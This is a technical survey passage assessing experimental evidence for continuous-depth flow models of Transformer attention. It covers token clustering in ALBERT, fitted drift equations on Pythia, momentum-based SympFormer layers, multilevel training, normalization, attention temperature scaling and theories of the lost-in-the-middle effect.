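For an infinite-depth limit, it matters more whether a deeper network follows the same path in smaller steps. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports a test on small Transformers of different depths, all trained on the same synthetic data. Their layer-by-layer similarity profiles changed with depth in qualitatively the same way, as if each network spread the same computation over its layers. Below a minimum depth, the predictions got worse. One would expect these results from networks that approach a common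 flow as depth increases. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of profiles, and a known algorithm can solve the task in seven steps.

### How to read the ALBERT histograms

The best-known evidence that tokens merge in a trained network comes from Geshkovski and colleagues, who plotted the cosine similarity between all pairs of tokens at successive layers of ALBERT XLarge v2. The share of pairs with a similarity close to 1 grows with depth.

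If the tokens form $m$ equal and well-separated groups, about $1/m$ of the pairs have a cosine near 1 and fall in that peak. The histogram alone cannot distinguish ten equal groups from a single group that contains a little under a third of the tokens, with the rest spread out, because both put about 10% of the pairs in the peak.

Three features of the experiment limit what one can infer from it:

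- ALBERT has tied weights, so it repeats one map. In a network with different weights in each layer, a group that one layer forms may come apart in the next.
- The plots use one paragraph from Wikipedia. A paragraph of 512 tokens gives about 131,000 pairs, but they all come from the same text, so the histogram cannot show how much the result varies between texts.
- The strongest clustering comes from the 48-layer run. Training adjusted the weights to give a useful output after layer 24 and never used the later layers, so these show only where the map leads when repeated.

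ALBERT also has several heads, trained matrices and feed-forward blocks. The histograms therefore show that some tokens move together in a real network, as the attention flow predicts, but not that attention is the cause.

### Trained matrices without feed-forward blocks

In a test of attention alone, Altafini observed that ALBERT's tokens merge before they align with the leading eigenvector. He put ALBERT-large's trained matrices into his normalized layer map, which has no feed-forward blocks, and ran ten tokens through 24 layers in 1,000 experiments.

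Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, repeated the test on four ALBERT models, again without feed-forward blocks and with random vectors as inputs. The tokens merged quickly in all four. The last two columns of the table give a rough prediction, calculated from the leading eigenvalues of the heads' summed value maps with the formulas for nearly merged tokens at step size 1.

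| Model | Layers | Leading eigenvalues | Factor for differences between tokens, per layer | Position of the merged tokens after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 3.86 and 3.77 | 0.21 | 80% of the initial misalignment remains |
| Large | 24 | 2.07 and 1.96 | 0.33 | 42% remains |
| XLarge | 24 | $1.55\pm0.06i$ | 0.39 | Turned by about 32° |
| XXLarge | 12 | $3.60\pm0.15i$ | 0.22 | Turned by about 23° |

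The matrices are not symmetric, and in the base model the two leading eigenvectors are almost parallel, so these percentages and angles are only estimates. They agree with Li and Altafini's observations. In the base model, tokens usually ended in the plane of the first two eigenvectors without aligning with the first. In a stack extended to 60 layers, they typically did align with it.

Two of the four models, XLarge and XXLarge, have complex leading eigenvalues, so their merged tokens would rotate forever. At the rates in the table, a full turn takes about 270 layers in XLarge and 190 in XXLarge. The networks have 24 and 12 layers, so the tokens would complete less than a tenth of a turn. Li and Altafini also never saw tokens split between two opposite points, although the theory allows this for a single head.

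BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have different weights in each layer, so the leading eigenvector changes from layer to layer. Li and Altafini sent 10,000 random tokens through each model and compared the tokens' alignment with each layer's leading eigenvector before and after that layer. The average alignment rose in almost every layer, and by more than it did for an average eigenvector, but it remained weak and did not build up with depth. In most of these models, the product of all the layer matrices up to a given depth did not give a clear common direction either. The tied-weight result therefore carries over only as a slight tilt in each layer, and the theorem about the final direction has no counterpart.

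They then restored the embeddings, the feed-forward blocks and the original normalization. Alignment weakened on every measure, including in ALBERT. They state that the tokens still merge, citing earlier work by Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada. In a working language model the merging cannot be complete, because the model computes a prediction from each token's vector, and identical vectors would give identical predictions. Token vectors can still have cosines very close to 1, since the output matrix can magnify small differences.

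These experiments keep the trained matrices but change the rest of the network and its inputs. They show that the clustering theorems describe behavior beyond the case of identity matrices, but they don't show how the tokens of real text behave in the full model.

### An equation fitted to Pythia

The opposite approach is to leave the network unchanged and look for an equation that fits its vectors. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) does this for two language models, Pythia-160M with 12 layers and Pythia-410M with 24.

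To get the moving point for each vocabulary item $v$, he averages the network's vectors, layer by layer, over all positions in a corpus where $v$ is the next word. For "dog", the average includes the vector at "the" in "he walked the dog" and the vector at "her" in "she fed her dog". With 25,000 Wikipedia articles, cut to 128 tokens each, he obtained 25,268 paths through Pythia-160M, each with 13 points in 768 dimensions. For an item that occurs five times, the noise in the average is about 40% of the typical distance between items, and for one that occurs more than a thousand times it is 2%.

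He projected these paths onto 16 principal components and fitted

$$z^{\ell+1}=z^\ell+a_\ell(z^\ell)+\sqrt{D_\ell(z^\ell)}\;\xi^\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the drift in layer $\ell$, $D_\ell$ is the covariance of what the drift leaves unexplained, and $\xi^\ell$ is random noise. He compared an affine drift (a matrix times the position plus a constant) with a quadratic one, and tested both on vocabulary items that he had left out of the fit.

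The quadratic drift was better at every transition in both models. In Pythia-160M, it explained a median of 83% of the variance of the steps, compared with 69% for the affine drift. In Pythia-410M, the medians were 83% and 76%. With 64 components, the quadratic drift lost its advantage in Pythia-410M, where it had 2,145 coefficients per output coordinate to learn from only 9,549 paths. Its advantage also disappeared in Pythia-160M when Quemy cut the data to the same size, so the reversal comes from a lack of data.

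### How much of the nonlinearity is real

Projection can make an affine relationship look curved. To check for this, Quemy constructed artificial steps that are exactly affine in all 768 dimensions and applied them to the real vectors. After projection to 16 components, the quadratic drift again performed best at all 12 transitions, with 88% of the margin it had on the real data. When he applied affine steps to a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors, the quadratic drift performed best at none. Most of the apparent curvature in 16 dimensions therefore comes from the non-Gaussian shape of the cloud of real vectors.

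At full width, the affine map explains between 57% and 91% of the variance of the average steps. A neural network that could fit nonlinear steps explained only 1 to 3 percentage points more. When Quemy planted a nonlinear term in the data, the same method detected about half of it. Correcting for this, he estimates that 3% of the average step is nonlinear. For 64,000 individual vectors, the median estimate is 17%, with a range of 2% to 25% across layers.

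Averaging over contexts removes most of what depends on the other words in a prompt, which is what attention supplies. What remains is nearly affine, and repeating one affine map cannot draw points to several separate destinations, so the average paths are a poor place to look for clusters. The 17% for individual vectors does not measure attention's effect either, because the fitted drift depends only on a vector's own position, and Quemy does not know whether attention or the feed-forward blocks produce the nonlinear part.

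The fitted equation predicts single steps better than whole paths. When Quemy started from the real first vectors and applied the equation 12 times, the simulated points were too close together, with 53% of the real spread in the middle of the network and about a quarter of it at the end. The likely cause is that the simulation draws new noise in every layer, while a real vocabulary item keeps its peculiarities from layer to layer. When each simulated point instead used the unexplained steps of one real item, the spread was between 93% and 119% of the real one until the final layer, where it was only 47%.

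The stochastic limits for random weights also have fresh noise in each layer, but the same noise acts on all tokens, while Quemy's equation gives each point its own noise. His noise term is whatever the drift does not explain, and he does not claim that it is a true diffusion.

### Density, rotation and a common push

If layers pushed vectors towards crowded regions, the drift would follow the gradient $g$ of the vectors' log density, possibly multiplied by a positive definite matrix $D$. The inner product of drift and gradient would then be $g^\top Dg$, which is positive wherever $g$ is nonzero.

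Quemy found no sign of this relation. The inner product of step and gradient was positive for 48% of the items, compared with 49% when he paired each step with another item's gradient. In artificial data built so that the relation holds, it was positive for every item. The average cosine between step and gradient was 0.008 lower than for the shuffled pairs, whereas in the artificial data it was 0.90 higher. Results were similar for a second corpus and for individual vectors.

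This does not necessarily contradict the attention flow, in which each token climbs a smoothed density of tokens. That density describes the tokens of one prompt, while Quemy's describes the whole vocabulary over a corpus. Tokens in a prompt could attract one another even if the vocabulary does not contract towards its crowded regions. Quemy makes the same point about theories in which attention lowers an energy within a given context.

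His other test bears on whether such an energy exists. A drift that is the gradient of a potential has no rotational part. Depending on the layer, the best potential he could fit explained 55% to 96% of what the unrestricted quadratic drift explained, leaving a rotational share of 4% to 45%. Projecting from 768 to 16 dimensions distorts this result too, since artificial steps that cannot rotate in 768 dimensions showed a rotational share of 1% to 23% in 16. The estimate for the last layer also rose from 4% to 19% when he made the penalty on large coefficients in the potential 100 times stronger.

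The larger rotational shares exceed what the projection produces, and artificial steps that keep the full affine map rotate about as much as the real ones. The rotation therefore comes mainly from the linear part of the layers. This agrees with the theory, which guarantees an energy only for special weights. Even a rotational share of zero would not mean that the network has a single energy, because Quemy fits a separate potential for each layer.

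He also found that about 76% of the squared length of the steps, in the median layer, is a shift that all vocabulary items share. Such a shift changes cosines without any attraction between similar points. For example, take two vectors of length 1 at right angles and add to both the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to each. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.9, but the distance between them stays the same. If ALBERT's layers also push all tokens in a common direction, the cosines in its histograms would grow for this reason too. The tokens would be closer together after normalization, but because of a push that does not depend on their similarity. To separate the two effects, one could subtract the average token in each layer before computing cosines.

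### Fitting an equation and testing the flow

Quemy compares his work with that of Sarfati and colleagues (2025), who fitted a stochastic equation to the paths of individual prompts. They assumed linear drift and noise that is the same in all directions and at all positions, but their simulated paths are close enough to the real ones to substitute for them. Quemy also compares his work with that of Fernando and Guitchounts (2025, 2026), who measured the geometry of individual prompts' paths through the layers. His fitted affine maps are closest to symmetric, and so closest to a gradient, in the last layer. He notes that Fernando and Guitchounts found the same pattern in 2026.

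These studies show that fairly simple equations can summarise how vectors move through a network. This is a weaker claim than saying the network follows a continuous flow, because Quemy fits a separate drift for each layer, with no constraint relating one layer's drift to the next. A stack of linear layers with independent random matrices would pass his test perfectly, since every step would be exactly affine, even though its weights do not change smoothly from layer to layer.

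His data also suggest that the layers differ a good deal. As a baseline he used distributions of steps that ignore the current position, either one for each layer or a single one for all layers. The single distribution predicted steps worse than the per-layer ones by 23 to 74 nats per step, where 23 nats means a probability about ten billion times smaller. Part of this gap could come from one layer with unusual steps, and the last layer does behave differently from the others. Still, the result is evidence against treating the weights as constant in depth.

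Testing the attention flow itself requires tracking all the tokens of one prompt together, because each token's movement depends on the others. A simpler way to test whether a network is close to any flow is to replace each layer with two copies, each with half the step size. If the layers are small steps, the output hardly changes. For a layer that adds $cx$ to $x$, one full step multiplies $x$ by $1+c$ and two half steps multiply it by $(1+c/2)^2$. With $c=0.1$, these factors are 1.1 and 1.1025, and after 24 layers the outputs of the two networks differ by about 6%. With $c=1$, the factors are 2 and 2.25, and the outputs differ by a factor of about 17.

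## Experiments that test predictions and designs taken from the flow

Fitted equations and cosine histograms can show that a network resembles a flow, but it may do so for many reasons. Researchers get stronger evidence by using the theory to choose a change, making it, and comparing the result with an otherwise identical baseline.

A lower loss shows that a design taken from the flow works, but not that the theory behind it is right. This applies to the rearranged layer of Lu and colleagues and to the random initial value matrices that Fedorov and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. To support the continuous limit itself, an experiment must test a prediction that would fail if the layers were not small steps.

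### Momentum layers from an accelerated flow

In the attention flow, the attention output is a token's velocity. Nesterov's method, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, adds momentum, so that the gradient changes the velocity and the velocity moves the point. *SympFormer* applies this idea to attention. Each token carries a velocity $v$ from layer to layer, and apart from normalization a layer computes

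$$v_{\text{new}}=a\,v+b\,\mathrm{Att}(x),\qquad x_{\text{new}}=x+v_{\text{new}},$$

with learned coefficients $a$ and $b$. The theory also calls for a correction. Softmax attention is a gradient flow only in a geometry that depends on where the tokens are, and in such a geometry freely moving tokens follow curved paths. The correction approximates this bending, using the attention weights.

The experiments compare an ordinary Transformer in the style of nanoGPT (a small open implementation of GPT-2), a momentum model without the correction, and two models that apply the correction at different points of the update. All four are trained to predict the next token, using about 100 million tokens from either TinyStories (simple children's stories) or OpenWebText (web pages).

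With four layers and vectors of 64 entries, the best corrected model lowered the loss from 2.659 to 2.572 on TinyStories and from 5.395 to 5.255 on OpenWebText, averaged over five seeds. Momentum alone accounts for at least 93% of each gain. The correction lowered the loss by a further 0.006 and 0.003, far less than the variation of about 0.04 between seeds. The corrected model took about twice as much GPU time as the baseline and had 6.7 million parameters instead of 3.4 million.

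A larger experiment used eight layers, vectors of 256 entries and ten seeds. In one version every layer had its own weights. In the other, called looped, the network ran two layers four times in a row. The table gives the validation loss, where lower is better.

| Model | TinyStories, separate weights | TinyStories, looped | OpenWebText, separate weights | OpenWebText, looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
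| Ordinary Transformer | 1.794 | 1.995 | 4.508 | 4.803 |
| Momentum only | 1.823 | 1.996 | 4.530 | 4.693 |
| Correction from the old velocity | 1.803 | 1.951 | 4.493 | 4.654 |
| Correction from the new velocity | 1.797 | 1.957 | 4.486 | 4.655 |

Here the correction helped in every column, by 0.02 to 0.04, well above the variation between seeds. The corrected models were clearly better than the ordinary Transformer only when looped. With separate weights, they were slightly worse on TinyStories and slightly better on OpenWebText. The corrected models needed about 70% more GPU time than the baseline, and the experiment doesn't show what the baseline would achieve with that much extra computation.

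The derivation assumes the same weights at every step, so a larger advantage in looped models would be consistent with it. But the correction itself contributes about 0.04 on OpenWebText in both versions. Most of the looped advantage there comes from momentum, which could help for other reasons. The velocity gives a repeated layer extra information on each pass. The separate starting velocities for each word and position also add about 13 million parameters at this width, compared with about 1.6 million in the two looped layers.

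The results support the design, at least for looped models. *SympFormer* states that the experiments test whether the correction is useful in a trained architecture, not how accurately the layers solve the underlying equation. The derivation also leaves out the causal multi-head attention, feed-forward blocks and learned coefficients that the models use.

The paper also proves a result about the many-layer limit of accelerated attention with tied weights and no softmax or normalization. Under some starting conditions, the flow's tokens become infinitely long at a finite time $T^*$. If the horizon $T$ is below $T^*$, the stack stays bounded and approaches the flow at rate $1/L$ as the number of layers $L$ grows. If $T$ is at least $T^*$, the longest token vector in the stack grows without limit as $L$ increases.

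Similarly, the solution of $dx/dt=x^2$ with $x(0)=1$ becomes infinite at time 1, while Euler's method gives 6.1 at that time with ten steps and 9.6 with twenty. A change of behaviour at a predicted horizon would be a sharper test of the continuous limit than a lower loss. The language models in the paper can't be used for this test because they use normalization.

### Shallow networks as coarse time grids

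If layers are time steps, a network with half as many layers should solve the same equation on a coarser grid. Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025), in *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*, used this idea to save computation. They split a 12-layer model into two 6-layer models, one with the odd layers and one with the even layers. Early in training, they trained each small model for 100 steps at a time and then copied its weights back. Each copied layer also pulled its neighbour towards it:

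$$\theta_{\text{neighbour}}\leftarrow(1-\delta)\,\theta_{\text{neighbour}}+\delta\,\theta_{\text{copied}}.$$

They repeated this 35 times and then trained the full model alone. Averaged over six seeds, the method reached the same training loss as 16,000 ordinary steps with an estimated 44% fewer arithmetic operations. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, not AdamW, and did not report performance on test tasks.

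Setting $\delta=1$ replaces a layer by its neighbour, which would do almost no harm if the two were nearly equal, and the numerical literature on differential equations would support this choice. Lauga and colleagues instead used 0.25, partly on the basis of their own experiments, because they expected $\delta=1$ to lose too much information in a network of only 12 layers. Their use of 0.25 is evidence against treating those layers as a fine time grid.

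The small models are also not quite coarse versions of the same flow. Covering the same horizon with half as many steps requires steps twice as long, but the method as described does not double the layers' outputs. If every layer adds $0.1x$ to $x$, two layers multiply $x$ by 1.21 and one layer with a doubled step multiplies it by 1.20, but one unchanged layer multiplies it by only 1.10.

Shallow networks also take less compute to train, regardless of any connection to an equation. About 58% of the full model's parameters are in the input and output layers, which all three networks share, so training the small models trains most of the parameters with less compute. A run with $\delta=0$ would show whether pulling neighbours together matters. Without that run, the result supports the training schedule but provides little evidence about the flow.

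### Normalization and attention scaling

The theory of normalization predicts that tokens merge exponentially fast when a model normalizes after each layer and much more slowly when it normalizes before each layer. Karagodin and colleagues tested this in networks with random weights, one attention head and 512-dimensional vectors. The average cosine between tokens rose as predicted. Tokens eventually merged faster with normalization after the layer, and schemes that rescale the attention output moved tokens faster at the start.

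The derivation uses identity matrices, so agreement with random ones shows that the ranking is fairly robust. However, the growing length of the token vectors is enough to explain the late slowdown, without a flow or any attraction between tokens. An update of length 1 at right angles to a token turns it by 45 degrees if the token has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if it has length 10.

Karagodin and colleagues trained no models and list this among their limitations. The evidence from trained models is indirect. Rigollet argues that slower merging confirms the practical view that normalizing before the layer makes better use of depth. But practitioners had adopted this placement before the theory existed, and they had another reason to, since it makes training deep networks more stable. Karagodin and colleagues also cite studies in which removing late layers from large language models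 had little effect. Growing token vectors would also explain this, but that would mean those late layers make poor use of depth.

For attention scaling there are tests on trained models. The theorem of Chen and colleagues makes $\log n$ the critical order of the inverse temperature $\beta$ for $n$ tokens. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, tested the more general form $\beta=c(\log n)^\xi$, where $\xi=1$ is the logarithmic rule:

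| Model | Test | Best exponent $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Perplexity on inputs longer than the 8,192 tokens used in training | About 2 to 2.5 |
| GPT-124M, trained from scratch | Fit to a separate learned $\beta$ for each context length up to 1,024 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

The logarithmic rule was best in neither case, even though an experiment similar to the second had originally motivated the $\log n$ rule in SSMax. However, these exponents describe small differences. Going from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens raises $\log n$ by only 15%, so $\beta$ grows by 15% for $\xi=1$ and by 33% for $\xi=2$.

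Hayase and Karakida explain the disagreement by counting competitors. For one token that attends to the others, let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose score is within $t$ of the highest score. A token at distance $t$ has its weight reduced by the factor $e^{-\beta t}$, so the $N(t)$ closest tokens keep a large total weight as long as $\beta$ is well below $\log N(t)/t$. The critical value is therefore

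$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

If all the other tokens are at distance $1-\rho$ from the highest score, then $\Lambda=\log n/(1-\rho)$, which is Chen and colleagues' critical value. But if ten tokens are within 0.1 of the top and a thousand within 0.5, the two ratios are $\log 10/0.1\approx 23$ and $\log 1000/0.5\approx 14$. The ten closest tokens then determine the critical value, and adding more distant tokens doesn't change it. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* similarly attributes the different scaling laws to the geometry of the scores, not to a disagreement between models.

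Hayase and Karakida report that the exponent calculated from a model's attention scores agrees with the best exponent in both tests. The prediction succeeds on trained networks, but it concerns a single softmax and does not involve depth, so it would hold even if the layers had no continuous limit.

### Why models neglect the middle of a long prompt

Language models often answer a question less accurately when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long prompt than when it is near the beginning or the end. Two papers from 2026 use continuous models of causal attention to explain this U-shaped pattern in accuracy, known as the lost-in-the-middle effect.

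Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, place $N$ tokens at random on a circle. Each token is attracted to earlier ones, with a weight that decays exponentially with their distance in the text at a rate $\lambda$. The model counts a retrieval as successful if the last token ends up near the starting point of a chosen source token. In the mean-field limit, the success rate does not depend on the source's position $s$, which runs from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end. The dependence appears only in a correction of order $1/N$, which is a sum of terms of the form

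$$\frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda(1-s)}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}\left(c+\frac{c^2}{2}Y+\frac{c^3}{12}Y^2+\dots\right),\qquad Y=\ln\frac{e^\lambda-1}{e^{\lambda s}-1},$$

where $c$ is proportional to the flow time. The factor in front favours recent tokens. The terms that contain $Y$ come from indirect influence, in which the source affects a later token and that token affects the last one. Early sources have more intermediaries, so these terms favour the beginning.

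Duerinckx and colleagues prove that the resulting curve has exactly one minimum if $\lambda>0$ and the flow time is short enough. For $\lambda=1$, one such term has these values:

| Position $s$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0.3$ | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| $c=1$ | 4.12 | 2.07 | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.52 | 1.58 |

The minimum is about 14% of the way through the prompt for $c=0.3$ and about 60% for $c=1$. The model therefore predicts a U-shape, but locating the minimum for a real network requires knowing its $c$ and $\lambda$. Duerinckx and colleagues reproduce the published accuracy curve but do not fit their formula to it. Their simulations in higher dimensions, with random matrices close to the identity, also give a U-shape.

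A bigger problem is that the effect is small. With 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of eight words, the score is about 0.157 at every position, which is what a last token unrelated to the source would get. The correction is only 0.0003 times a sum of terms like those in the table. A trained model has learned to find the relevant passage by matching it to the question, but this model has no mechanism for doing so.

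In the same work as their theorem on convergence to a single flow, Huan and Yuan measure sensitivity instead of retrieval. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to each input token, square its length, and divide by the sum of these squares over all positions. The adjoint equation, which runs backwards through the layers, gives these gradients. It splits the sensitivity into one part that passes along the residual connections, one that passes through causal attention, and one that comes from local terms.

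Causal attention can favour early tokens because they influence more of the later ones. Residual connections can preserve a preference for the end if the loss already depends mostly on the last positions. Huan and Yuan show that neither mechanism alone forces a U-shape, and give sufficient conditions for the two ends to outweigh the middle. They do not check these conditions in a production language model. In their simulations, each proposed remedy controlled its intended quantity, but some did not consistently reduce the neglect of the middle.

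Neither explanation depends on continuous depth. Suppose that two ordinary layers each replace every token by the average of itself and all earlier tokens. The influence of token $k$ on the last of $N$ tokens is then

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=k}^{N}\frac1j\approx\frac1N\ln\frac Nk.$$

For $N=1{,}000$, this is 0.0075 for the first token and 0.0007 for the 500th. Early tokens therefore have an advantage after two layers with full-sized steps, and a preference for recent positions would add the other side of the U. Huan and Yuan also cite Borun Chowdhury, who derives a U-shape in closed form for an untrained decoder with this kind of averaging.

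The theories make different predictions that experiments could test. In the kinetic model, the advantage of the last positions disappears when $\lambda=0$, so a network trained without a preference for nearby tokens should do best at the beginning and worst at the end. If Chowdhury is right, the U-shape should already be present before training, whereas in Huan and Yuan's account training can strengthen or weaken it. Measuring one network's sensitivity to each position before and after training would show how much of the effect comes from the architecture.
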